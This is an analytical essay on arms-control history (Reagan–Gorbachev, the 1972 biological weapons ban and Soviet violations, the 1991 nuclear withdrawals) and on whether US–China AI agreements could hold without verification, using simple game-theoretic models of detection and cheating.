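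An American offer to support political reform in China would sound to Xi like an invitation to follow Gorbachev. Washington could more safely support something he already wants, such as a successful summit or a change in an international body. That is one attraction of the loose pledge on UN reform that Xi, Trump and Putin made in 2026. Any Chinese leader who remembers the 1991 London summit will also want the United States to deliver its half of a bargain before he delivers his.

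### Trust, signals or decline

Scholars disagree about why Gorbachev and Reagan succeeded. Nicholas Wheeler, a British political scientist, argues in *Trusting Enemies* (2018) that the two leaders formed a bond in which each stopped calculating whether the other would betray him. *Interpersonal Diplomacy* (Holmes and Wheeler, 2026) adds an account of how such bonds form, drawing on the sociologist Randall Collins, who studied how people come to feel solidarity when they are physically together, attend to the same thing and share a mood. The two leaders' meeting in the pool house in Geneva fits that description well.

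Wheeler's critics doubt how often such bonds can form. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-4*, one reviewer called his conditions "extraordinarily demanding". Each leader must first be able to accept that their own defences may look threatening to the other. Only one of his three cases ended in both a bond and an agreement.

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Kydd attributes Washington's growing trust in Gorbachev to costly signals. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Gorbachev sincerely wants peace. Suppose also that a sincere leader would pull out of Afghanistan with a probability of, say, 80 per cent, and an aggressive one with a probability of 20 per cent. If he pulls out, Washington should raise its estimate that he is sincere to 80 per cent. A second signal with the same probabilities would raise it to about 94 per cent. A warm handshake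 would leave the estimate at 50 per cent, because either kind of leader would offer one.

In an article published in the winter of 2000–01, the American political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth attributed the Soviet retreat to economic weakness. They argued that the country was falling behind, could not afford its commitments and was shut out of the international networks in which companies were developing new technology. In their view, almost any leader would have had to retreat, and even conservative officers came to see this. Gorbachev's own words support their argument. Days before Reykjavik, he warned his advisers that the Soviet Union would lose a new arms race because it was "at the limit of our capabilities".

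The timing of changes in American opinion could help distinguish these accounts. If meetings created the trust, those who took part should have changed their minds soon afterwards, before people who stayed at home. If costly steps created it, everyone who saw those steps should have become more trusting, whether or not they had met Gorbachev. In May 1987, after two summits, Reagan assured a conservative friend that he still believed he was dealing with an evil empire. He took the phrase back a year later, after the missile treaty and two weeks after Soviet troops had begun to leave Afghanistan. This timing favours Kydd's account, although Reagan may have been telling his friend what the friend wanted to hear.

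Weinberger, whom Shultz had kept off the plane to Geneva, saw the same Soviet concessions as Reagan until he resigned in November 1987, but he never believed in Gorbachev. Bush had all the evidence Reagan had seen but still ordered his review, as if the trust had belonged to Reagan personally. He became confident only during 1989, when he met Gorbachev at Malta and Gorbachev let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. Because both happened within weeks, his case also can't show whether personal contact or Soviet conduct built the trust.

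To test Brooks and Wohlforth's argument that economic decline drove Soviet retrenchment, historians would need to know what Gorbachev's rivals for the leadership would have done. If the rivals' private papers contained plans for similar cuts, Gorbachev's character and his meetings with Reagan would matter less. The known record is evidence against a strong version of the argument, because the economy was already stagnant in 1983, when Yuri Andropov's negotiators walked out of the missile talks. Economic decline explains why Gorbachev wanted a way out of the arms race, but a poorer Soviet Union could also have cut spending while keeping its borders closed and refusing to admit inspectors.

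The costly steps probably did the most to change American minds. The meetings probably contributed less, by making Reagan willing to look at those steps. Good staff work also mattered. According to a review of declassified American records in War on the Rocks, the bureaucratic skill of Paul Nitze, Reagan's veteran arms negotiator, was as essential to the 1987 treaty as Reagan's ambition and Gorbachev's hopes.

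### "Reagan-Gorbachev No. 2"

After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Charles Payne, a Fox Business presenter, said that it had a chance to become "a Reagan-Gorbachev No. 2". An essay in The Cipher Brief compared the new AI dialogue with Reykjavik and expressed hope that Trump and Xi would succeed where Reagan and Gorbachev had failed. It claimed that Gorbachev spoke ever after of a sense of personal failure, but Savranskaya and Blanton's documents record him saying on the flight home from Iceland that he was "even more of an optimist". The essay also leaves out the treaty that followed 14 months later, which is the most useful part of the precedent. After failing to abolish all nuclear weapons on trust, the leaders agreed to abolish one kind and use inspectors to check compliance.

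Gordon Chang, a longtime critic of Beijing, answered Payne that China would first "have to find a Gorbachev". He thinks Xi abhors Gorbachev's legacy, is expanding China's nuclear forces and has repeatedly refused to discuss limits on them. He also thinks Trump flatters Xi before getting anything from him, whereas Reagan praised Gorbachev only once the two were working well together.

Chang overstates his case in places. He writes that Beijing will not discuss keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, citing the Geneva talks of May 2024, but Xi endorsed human control of those decisions in Lima six months later. He also infers from Xi's fondness for an old imperial phrase that Xi thinks China is the world's only sovereign state, but the phrase is weak evidence for that. He quotes experts who describe China as deep in debt and weakening. If Brooks and Wohlforth are right that weakness made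 Moscow ready to deal, China's weakness would support Payne's comparison.

His main objection still holds. Gorbachev wanted reforms that he could not afford without an end to the arms race, so Reagan could help him by agreeing to cuts. Xi sees advanced AI as a source of growth and power, and he mainly wants Washington to give him access to chips, which Trump restricted further in November. Neither president has yet made a concession on AI as large as leaving Afghanistan or opening a missile plant to foreigners.

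ChinaTalk's *Prestige on the Cheap*, a podcast with the historian Sergey Radchenko, draws a less flattering parallel with Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev. They too enjoyed each other's company, and Brezhnev also led a confident rival that expected to gain ground. Their détente collapsed within a decade, but the ABM Treaty they signed in 1972 lasted 30 years. Each side could use satellites to check compliance by watching the other's large radars and missile launchers.

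## Two arms commitments without inspections: the 1972 biological weapons ban and the 1991 nuclear withdrawals

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in April 1972, about six weeks before Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty. Satellites could not verify the ban, and the convention did not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union secretly violated it from the day it came into force. President Bush knew a good deal about these violations by September 1991, when he announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from most of its forces and asked Gorbachev to do the same. There were no inspectors for these withdrawals either, but Moscow seems to have done most of what it promised.

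### Why Washington accepted an unverified ban

In November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would confine its research to defence. A six-month review had concluded that the weapons gave the country no compelling military advantage. Germs work slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the army that spreads them, and Washington already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The 1972 treaty therefore required the United States to give up only what Nixon had already renounced, so if Moscow cheated, Washington would be no worse off than if Moscow had never signed.

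To find a germ weapons laboratory, inspectors would have needed access to vaccine plants, hospitals and breweries across the Soviet Union, and Moscow would not have let them in. The negotiators of the 1972 ban settled for giving member states the right to complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

American officials may not have believed all their claims that biological weapons were useless. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that secret American field trials had shown that germs could kill on a huge scale. The reviewer finds it plausible that Nixon misled poorer countries to discourage them from acquiring a cheap counter to American nuclear weapons. A Soviet general who knew about the trials could have concluded from them that the weapons were useful.

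The convention also defines a biological weapon partly by intent. It bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. This wording covers organisms that nobody had invented in 1972, but a laboratory may grow the same plague bacteria to test a vaccine or to make a better weapon. The 2015 cyber pledge had a similar weakness. The later Chemical Weapons Convention also used an intent-based definition but added lists of substances and threshold quantities, as MP-IDSA (2023), an Indian defence institute, explains. An inspector can weigh a chemical and compare the result with a threshold. Weighing is much less useful for bacteria, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a small sample in days.

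### The Soviet programme

In 1973, a year after signing the convention, the Soviet government founded Biopreparat, an organisation that did weapons work behind a civilian front. Its institutes researched, developed and produced biological weapons, according to David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in the later visits to Soviet sites (Kelly 2002, in *Verification Yearbook 2002*). Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, put its staff at about 30,000. The army also ran its own laboratories.

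Soviet officials had several reasons to cheat. Genetic engineering was just becoming possible, and leading Soviet biologists, whose field had suffered badly under Stalin, could get money for it by promising the army new weapons. Many officials also assumed that the Americans were cheating, and leaders who believed this would have seen nothing to gain by stopping alone. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff wrote in 2000 that US intelligence had encouraged this belief by using double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing American programme. If so, the United States helped to undermine the treaty.

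### From Sverdlovsk to the first admission

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a closed industrial city in the Urals, and at least 66 people died. When the US government asked about the deaths in March 1980, the Soviet government replied that people had eaten contaminated meat. The lie was plausible because anthrax occurs in livestock in the region and people can catch it from meat. It was also hard to disprove, because foreign doctors could not visit and the KGB had taken the hospital records.

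Washington had also damaged its own credibility by accusing Moscow in 1981 of supplying its allies in Southeast Asia with a toxin weapon known as yellow rain. Scientists who examined the yellow spots found them full of pollen, and several concluded that they were bee droppings. Outsiders who had followed that dispute had reason to be careful about accepting American claims about Sverdlovsk.

The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had helped persuade Nixon's government to give up biological weapons, was one of them. He talked to Soviet health officials in Moscow in 1986, arranged for them to present their case in the United States in 1988, and called their explanation plausible. He had no obvious wish to deceive anyone, but he was relying on what Soviet officials chose to show him. Kydd describes this problem for go-betweens who lack sources of their own.

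Meselson later helped prove that the contaminated meat explanation was false. In 1992 and 1993 his team interviewed families in the city and mapped where the victims had been on 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres downwind from the laboratory. Sheep and cows had died along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Contaminated meat would not explain why the deaths followed the wind direction. Tissue samples that two Soviet pathologists had hidden also showed that the victims had inhaled the anthrax.

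By then defectors had exposed the wider programme. American and British intelligence had collected an "impressive catalogue" of evidence by the mid-1980s, Kelly writes, but senior politicians took it up only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in late 1989. He could explain what the work was for, which satellite photographs of a laboratory could not show. Bush and Thatcher challenged Gorbachev in 1990, and he denied that there was an offensive programme. The journalist David Hoffman, in *The Dead Hand* (2009), used a Soviet official's papers to show that a Politburo member had written to Gorbachev about the programme in May 1990.

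Gorbachev had opened a missile plant to American inspectors. His concessions on missiles and Afghanistan had given Bush good reason to trust him on those subjects, but they were poor evidence that he could be trusted on biological weapons. Bush and Thatcher also had reason not to press him too hard, because they wanted him to stay in power. Kelly thinks the turmoil in Moscow reduced the pressure they could apply, though he adds that no investigation would have been possible in earlier years.

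Sixteen years passed between the convention's entry into force and the first foreign visit to a Biopreparat site.

### The visits

Gorbachev agreed to let a British and American team visit four Biopreparat institutes, and the visits took place in January 1991. The governments first had to agree on which sites the team would see, how long it would stay and which vaccinations its members would need. While they negotiated, the Soviet side cleaned up the institutes and prepared cover stories.

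Some of the cover stories were weak. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, officials kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some test chambers on the pretext of quarantine. At Koltsovo in Siberia, a technician admitted that the institute was working on smallpox, and his superiors contradicted him. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said that sealed milling machines were for grinding salt. The visitors saw enough to be sure they were being misled, but they could not take samples freely or study documents, so they left without proof that Moscow would have had to accept.

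A Soviet team made a return visit to four American sites that December. It saw rusting filling lines at Pine Bluff in Arkansas and half-dismantled test chambers at Fort Detrick in Maryland, left over from the programme that Nixon had closed, and claimed that the United States was keeping them in reserve. But Alibek, who was on the team, later said the trip convinced him that the American programme really had ended. He left Biopreparat soon afterwards and defected in 1992. An earlier visit might have weakened the belief that justified the Soviet programme, at least among those honest enough to report what they saw.

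Boris Yeltsin, who became Russia's leader as the Soviet Union broke up, was more candid. He had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, and in 1992 he admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. In a joint statement with Britain and the United States that September, Russia said it had ended offensive work and would accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time. The visits continued until 1994, and Russian teams also went to American and British sites. But the Russian army never opened its biological laboratories. Kelly concludes that the agreement "failed dramatically" because Russia would not give a full account of the Soviet programme or of the inherited work it was still doing. Yeltsin had ordered the programme to stop, but he depended on some of the officers who had run it to carry out the order, and his word evidently did not get foreigners into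 the military laboratories.

### The protocol of 2001

From 1995 the convention's members negotiated a protocol to add the verification measures missing from the 1972 text. It would have required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories, receive visits and accept investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft protocol in 2001. Other governments knew that Washington disliked the draft, but few expected it to reject the negotiations as well, according to Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*.

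According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the main American objections were that the protocol would not catch cheats, that a cheat could use it to claim a clean record, and that visitors would learn the secrets of biotechnology companies and American biodefence laboratories. The first objection had some merit. A vaccine maker and a weapons maker need much the same equipment, so a visit may not show whether a site makes vaccines or weapons. The convention also allows military research, even in secret, if it is for defence, as openDemocracy pointed out. The visits of January 1991 support both sides, because the team found no conclusive proof but came away much better informed.

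The last objection looked worse that September, when The New York Times revealed secret American biodefence projects. In one, the CIA had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb to study how it worked. Jenni Rissanen, who followed the negotiations in Geneva, wrote in the same yearbook as Kelly that diplomats told her the United States had left this work out of its annual declarations to other members. American officials said the work was defensive and therefore legal, and other governments had to rely on that assurance, as they had relied on Moscow's.

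Washington proposed national criminal laws, extradition agreements and voluntary procedures for answering suspicions. Rissanen thought this inadequate, and noted that American accusations of cheating strengthened the case for inspectors, who could separate sound accusations from poorly supported ones. There was still no inspectorate in 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine and became the first country to use the convention's right to complain to the Security Council. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation, and most members abstained.

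### Bush's broadcast and Gorbachev's answer

In August 1991 hard-liners held Gorbachev captive for three days during a failed coup and took the case he would have used to authorise a nuclear strike. Some Soviet republics were already moving towards independence, and at the end of that year 3,429 long-range warheads were outside Russia, according to the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016). American officials worried more about short-range weapons, because there were many more of them, scattered among army units, and some, such as nuclear artillery shells, were small enough to steal.

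On 27 September, five weeks after the coup, Bush announced on television that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons, meaning those for use in battle, off its ships and attack submarines. He also took bombers off alert. Gorbachev replied on 5 October, and Yeltsin went further in January 1992. These pledges are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

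| Tactical weapons | Bush, September 1991 | Gorbachev, October 1991 | Yeltsin, January 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells, short-range missile warheads, nuclear mines | Destroy all (the US had no mines left) | Destroy all | Confirmed; production stopped |
| Weapons on ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft | Withdraw all; destroy many | Withdraw all to storage | Destroy a third |
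| Warheads for air defence missiles | None left | Withdraw to storage; destroy some | Destroy half |
| Bombs for tactical aircraft | Keep some in Europe | Store, if the US did the same | Destroy half |

A treaty would have taken years. The two governments had just signed one on long-range nuclear weapons after nine years of negotiation, and its hundreds of pages of rules did not cover nuclear artillery shells. To verify the destruction of such small objects, inspectors would have had to enter warhead stores and dismantling plants, which both armed forces guarded closely. The Soviet Union, which had dissolved by the end of 1991, might not have lasted until the first draft.

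Bush also hoped to help Gorbachev. The generals who had led the coup were in prison and the others were in no position to resist, so Gorbachev could order cuts if he had an American step to answer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended*, Bush decided to take the "chastened" leaders in Moscow at their word when they offered to discuss deep reductions. The National Security Archive's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016) points out that some of the ideas were Gorbachev's own from years earlier. That must have made them easier for him to accept.

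Bush also did not have to sacrifice much. The staff of the Joint Chiefs had studied nuclear artillery at the request of their chairman, General Colin Powell, and called it expensive, unreliable and, because conventional weapons had become so accurate, largely obsolete. But Paul Wolfowitz, a senior Pentagon official, strongly opposed getting rid of it, according to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. West Germans had never liked weapons whose short range meant they would explode in Germany. The navy had trouble visiting ports in countries that did not want nuclear weapons there.

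Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, calls the measures "unilateral-reciprocal". Each side acted on its own and challenged the other to follow. Osgood had recommended much the same approach in 1962, though he had advised starting small. Koch reports that the American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994. Obsolete long-range weapons account for part of the reduction.

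### How much did Russia withdraw?

By May 1992 the Russian army had finished the most urgent part, bringing home the tactical weapons from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The new governments there, which had no reason to lie for Moscow, confirmed it. American money helped to secure the weapons under a law that Bush signed in December 1991, and the Americans who delivered containers and equipment saw at least some of the work.

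Nobody outside Russia can say how many warheads it destroyed. According to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, the CIA estimated in November 1991 that Gorbachev's pledges covered almost 75 per cent of Soviet tactical warheads, but doubted that he could carry them out. Moscow never published a total. Outside estimates for 1991 run from about 15,000 to more than 21,000, so three quarters could mean about 11,000 warheads or about 16,000. That difference is larger than Russia's tactical stockpile today, which American analysts put at no more than about 2,000. Outsiders also could not check Yeltsin's promises to destroy a third of one type and half of another, because they did not know the starting numbers.

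In 2000 the Russian foreign minister said that the cuts to naval, air defence and aircraft weapons were complete and that the destruction of the ground weapons was nearly finished. In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, an American assistant secretary of state, said there was "considerable concern" that Russia had not done everything it promised. The Russian foreign ministry replied that the initiatives were a goodwill gesture and not an obligation, but insisted that Russia had cut its tactical weapons to a quarter of their 1991 level.

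The doubts centre on ground-launched weapons, which Gorbachev had promised to eliminate completely. In 2023 Vladimir Putin said that Russia had given Belarus Iskanders, short-range ground-launched missiles that can carry nuclear warheads, and later that the first warheads had arrived there. If Putin was telling the truth, Russia either kept warheads of the kind it had promised to destroy or has since made new ones. Even so, analysts broadly agree that Russia has far fewer tactical nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union had.

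### Interest, concealment, gain and time

The most important difference between the two promises is that in 1991 both governments wanted to be rid of the weapons anyway. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, cheating always scores one point more. Suppose the forbidden weapons also have drawbacks for their owner, such as expense, accidents and the risk of theft. If those drawbacks outweigh the extra point, keeping the promise is the better choice whatever the rival does, so the government doesn't need to check whether the rival is cheating. Bush could therefore act first, although he had learned only the year before that Moscow was breaking the germ weapons ban.

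Nixon was in the same position in 1969. If his officials really believed that germs had little military use, their mistake was to assume that Moscow had reached the same conclusion. A Soviet leader who expected genetic engineering to produce much better weapons would have had far more reason to cheat. Interests can also change. Russia's conventional forces decayed in the 1990s while NATO expanded, so Moscow came to see the tactical weapons that had frightened it in 1991 as insurance.

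Cheating on the nuclear pledges is easier to detect than cheating on the biological weapons ban, but by less than one might expect. A warhead in a bunker is about as hard to find as a flask in a freezer, and no foreigner watched Russia destroy its nuclear artillery shells. But an army that means to fire such shells has to keep guards, special vehicles and trained crews near its guns, and a foreign intelligence service has a fair chance of noticing them. Biological weapons work can go on inside an ordinary research institute. Moscow maintained a plausible cover story for more than ten years, even after such work had killed dozens of people in a large city.

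A secret breach would also have gained Moscow less in 1991. It could lawfully keep thousands of long-range warheads, so a few hundred hidden shells would hardly have changed the balance. The United States could have tolerated such a breach, too. The Los Angeles Times noted that a single Trident missile submarine, which Bush's plan left alone, could destroy the 50 largest Soviet cities within half an hour. A country that broke the biological weapons ban, by contrast, could hope to be the only great power with such weapons. The value of that monopoly is doubtful, because Washington might have answered an epidemic with nuclear weapons, and historians have found little sign that Moscow had a clear plan for using its germ weapons. Moscow still spent heavily on its biological programme for almost two decades.

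Both commitments outlasted the leaders who made them. The convention is still in force and nearly every country belongs to it, but the Soviet Union violated it under four leaders, from Brezhnev to Gorbachev. Since 2021 the US State Department has said that it believes Russia has an offensive programme, which Moscow denies. The nuclear pledges had no legal force, and Gorbachev was out of office within three months of making his. Yeltsin renewed them because he was also worried about loose warheads. The 1987 missile treaty, which did provide for inspections, was close to collapse when *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* (Sokov and Potter, 2018) reviewed the pledges' record.

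A government can abandon such pledges without formally withdrawing from anything. In 1991 Bush promised to take nuclear cruise missiles off attack submarines, but no treaty stops a successor from putting them back. The United States is now developing a nuclear cruise missile for those submarines, and the navy is due to have it by 2034.

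## Whether an AI agreement can hold without verification

The nuclear withdrawals of 1991 needed no inspectors partly because both governments wanted to be rid of the weapons. Some promises about AI would likewise commit governments to things they already want to do. Others would require a government to give up something valuable, and whether it kept its word would depend on what it could gain by cheating and how likely it was to be caught.

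### How much detection a promise needs

Suppose two governments promise to hold back on some use of AI. In each period, say a year, both score *R* if both hold back. A government that cheats in secret scores *T*, which is more than *R*. In each period the other side has a chance *q* of discovering the cheating. If it does, the agreement collapses and both score *P*, which is less than *R*, in every later period. Governments care less about the future than the present, so a point next period is worth only *d* points now, a point in the period after that *d*², and so on. (In the earlier inspection example, *d* stood for the chance of discovery. Here it is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1.)

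A government that cheats for one period gains *T* − *R*. With probability *q* it then loses *R* − *P* in every later period. Those losses are worth *d*(*R* − *P*) + *d*²(*R* − *P*) + …, which adds up to *d*(*R* − *P*)/(1 − *d*). Holding back is the better choice if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

*q* · *d*(*R* − *P*)/(1 − *d*) ≥ *T* − *R*

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives the condition for a stable agreement:

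*d* · *q* · (*R* − *P*) ≥ (1 − *d*) · (*T* − *R*)

The same condition applies to a government that plans to keep cheating until the other side finds out, because it takes the same gamble in each period.

With *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the condition gives these results:

| Situation | *T* | *d* | Lowest *q* that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest gain, patient governments | 5 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Modest gain, impatient governments | 5 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
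| Decisive lead, patient governments | 20 | 0.9 | 0.94 |

In the first row, 0.9 × *q* × 2 must be at least 0.1 × 2, so a one-in-nine chance of discovering cheating each period is enough. Spies and satellites might achieve that without inspectors. Impatience raises the required chance sixfold. A government may be impatient because it faces a crisis or expects the agreement to collapse soon anyway. If cheating brings a decisive lead, the other side has to catch it almost every time.

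If the payoff from cheating (*T*) is no larger than the payoff from mutual compliance (*R*), as was roughly the case in 1991, the agreement is stable even when the chance of discovery (*q*) is zero. But if *T* is above 21 and the discount factor (*d*) is 0.9, even certain discovery would not deter cheating, because the cheat keeps one period's gain before the other side reacts.

### False alarms, late discoveries and reluctant accusers

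The model assumes no false accusations. Suppose instead that in each period there is a chance *f* that one side wrongly concludes the other has cheated and ends the agreement. In the first row of the table, the required chance of discovery rises from 0.11 to 0.11 + 2*f*, because a government gains less by keeping an agreement that may collapse anyway. If *f* is 0.1, the requirement is 0.31, and the agreement lasts only ten periods on average, even if both sides are honest.

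The model's result also depends on a government acting when it discovers cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Bush and Thatcher's caution over the Soviet germ weapons programme supports this. If a government acts on only half of its discoveries, its chance of discovering cheating must be twice as high to deter it. That is impossible in the decisive-lead case, where the required chance was already 0.94.

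Unequal power and timing make the problem even harder. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models two countries that have paused the development of advanced AI, with one six months behind the other. If the weaker country secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would catch up in 12 months. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret effort that began two years into it would take less than six months. Discovering the cheating would be of little use to the leader unless it happened before the weaker country caught up.

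In Gan's main example, a 32 per cent chance of discovering cheating in time is enough to make it unprofitable. Because the time available to discover it keeps shrinking, the two countries have to pay for ever closer monitoring, and after about 19 months the cost exceeds what they gain from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months. A rival with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these timings are not forecasts. But the same problem could arise in proposals such as Plan A, in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. A monitoring system that was good enough in 2035 might not be by 2037.

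### What a channel can change

Leaders and their deputies can use a channel to reduce false alarms by agreeing in advance on what counts as a breach and by warning each other of accidents. In the modest-gain example, cutting the chance of a false alarm from 0.1 to 0.02 would lower the required chance of discovery from 0.31 to 0.15, so weaker monitoring could be enough.

The presidents can also give both sides more to lose by attaching trade and diplomatic benefits to an AI agreement. Suppose these benefits are worth one point per period, and a cheat keeps them only until the other side finds out. In the decisive-lead case, the chance of discovery needed to deter cheating falls from 0.94 to 0.63. Reciprocal support for reforms could work this way. But a dispute over the benefits may also end the AI agreement, as could happen if the trade truce lapses in January 2027.

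A channel cannot reveal a breach that a state means to hide. If one president asks the other whether his country is cheating, he will say no whether or not it is. Gorbachev denied the Soviet germ weapons programme in 1990 even though he and Bush had a working relationship. A good relationship may even make discovery less likely if officials stop looking hard or keep their suspicions to themselves.

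### Which AI promises could survive

Possible AI promises vary a great deal in how visible a breach would be and how much a government could gain from one.

| Promise | Could the rival see a breach? | Gain from a secret breach |
|---|---|---|
| Warn of dangerous AI incidents | Often, if the incident reaches its own networks | Small: avoids embarrassment and hides a weakness |
| Share methods for testing models | Yes, if the methods never arrive; no, if the other side does not use them | Small |
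| Keep dangerous models from non-state groups | Yes, if a company publishes the model; seldom, if someone steals it | Usually small, though companies may lose sales by complying |
| Keep humans in control of nuclear launches | No | Very small |
| Keep humans in control of other military decisions | Hardly ever | Possibly large: speed in battle |
| Limit the training of advanced models | Partly: large data centres are visible, but their use is not | Possibly decisive |

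Incident warnings are a good place to start because the victim of an AI break-in has its own evidence. A government that stayed silent would risk its rival tracing the attack and assuming the worst. The two sides still have to agree on which incidents warrant a warning. In a post in the summer of 2026, China Central Television, the state broadcaster, asked Washington to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), recommended basing talks on that distinction and starting with a narrow definition.

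Sharing test methods involves little temptation to cheat, although careless sharing can give away secrets. Lack of capacity may be the bigger obstacle. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) points out that neither government has an institution with both the technical ability to test models and authority over national security. Without one, a government could receive a test method from the other country and never use it.

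Both governments have good reason to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. Even McGuire, who doubts that Beijing would keep most AI promises, accepts that a biological weapon made with AI could be catastrophic for both countries. But many Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Beijing has made them central to its global AI strategy. Restricting them would hurt China more than it would hurt the American companies that keep their best models private.

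China Central Television also wanted proof that any rules would bind American companies first. According to the Center for American Progress, Washington has already limited the release of some American models, while its voluntary framework exempts Chinese open-weight models. But Washington has kept the framework secret, so Beijing has little way to check how it works. Publishing it would be an easy way to make the American half of such a promise more believable.

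An agreement to keep nuclear launches under human control would be almost impossible to monitor, but it may not need monitoring, because a state would probably gain no more by cheating while its rival complied than it would if both complied. In other military decisions, the speed of software increases the gain from cheating, and a breach would be just as hard to detect because human judgement leaves no physical trace that inspectors could measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with the 1987 missile treaty, under which inspectors could tell the banned SS-20 from the similar SS-25 by the neutrons their warheads gave off.

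Violations of limits on training are hard to detect and offer the largest possible gain. On 8 September 2026 Bessent rejected a pause in AI development, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This reasoning fits a prisoner's dilemma, but it also fits an assurance game in which a government expects the other side to refuse.

The gain from cheating depends on what leaders believe about the danger. A country that wins the race may gain nothing if it cannot control the system it builds. Aarne and Petrie calculate in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that a government would need to put its odds of winning at three to one before cheating looked rational. Their assumptions, which they consider reasonable, include a fairly high shared fear of catastrophe and a modest extra reward for winning. A leader who thinks the danger is exaggerated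 would cheat with a much lower chance of winning.

### Why governments refuse close inspection

Inspectors could make even promises that are tempting to break safer, but governments rarely let them in. The political scientist Jane Vaynman has counted about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states. That number is surprisingly small, because arms races are expensive and enough inspectors would let each side prove it was keeping its promises, so neither would need to trust the other.

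Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspectors learn more than whether a country is complying. In their model, one country may arm in secret and another may monitor it. An agreement must make cheating visible enough to deter it, but it must also keep the monitored country safe, because a rival that learns enough about its defences may do better by attacking or out-arming it than by keeping the agreement. If catching cheating requires more access than is safe to give, no agreement will be acceptable to both countries.

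Iraq under Saddam Hussein shows why a state might obstruct inspections even when it has little left to hide. Saddam had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but he kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the security service that protected him, which was accused of hiding the weapons. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. He therefore had a reason to keep the inspectors out, but American officials took his refusal as evidence that he still had weapons.

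Democracies have had similar fears. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material were. If France had found out, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The 1987 missile treaty eased such fears by limiting where inspectors could go and using a sensor that did not reveal the design of permitted missiles.

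When inspections are too dangerous, an agreement can still work if each country's own intelligence is good enough to deter the other from cheating. Coe and Vaynman call this a closed deal. Warships suit such deals because they are large, slow to build and unlike anything civilians use. Cyber weapons do not, and most AI is more like a cyber weapon than a warship. A data centre that trains a medical model can also train a military one, so a government that banned the data centre would lose both. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes the same dilemma for technology in general, in which states want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up its civilian value.

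AI laboratories also keep their most valuable secrets in the places inspectors would need to see. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that weights, unlike nuclear material, face no physical limits on copying and distribution. An inspector might therefore leave with a copy of the entire model.

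A trusted third party could reduce this risk by telling each government only whether the other was complying. Coe and Vaynman warn that a government may doubt the monitor's neutrality or fear, as Iraq did with good reason, that its rival has spies on the staff.

### What anyone can check now

Most current proposals focus on chips because advanced AI needs so many of them and only a few companies can make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Governments can therefore track new chips from the factory fairly easily, but the chips they have failed to track are a bigger problem.

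In the best public count, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think that investigators could trace all but about a million. Knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is, and Epoch AI has found the buildings that house only about 15 per cent of the chips, though it surveyed only the largest data centres.

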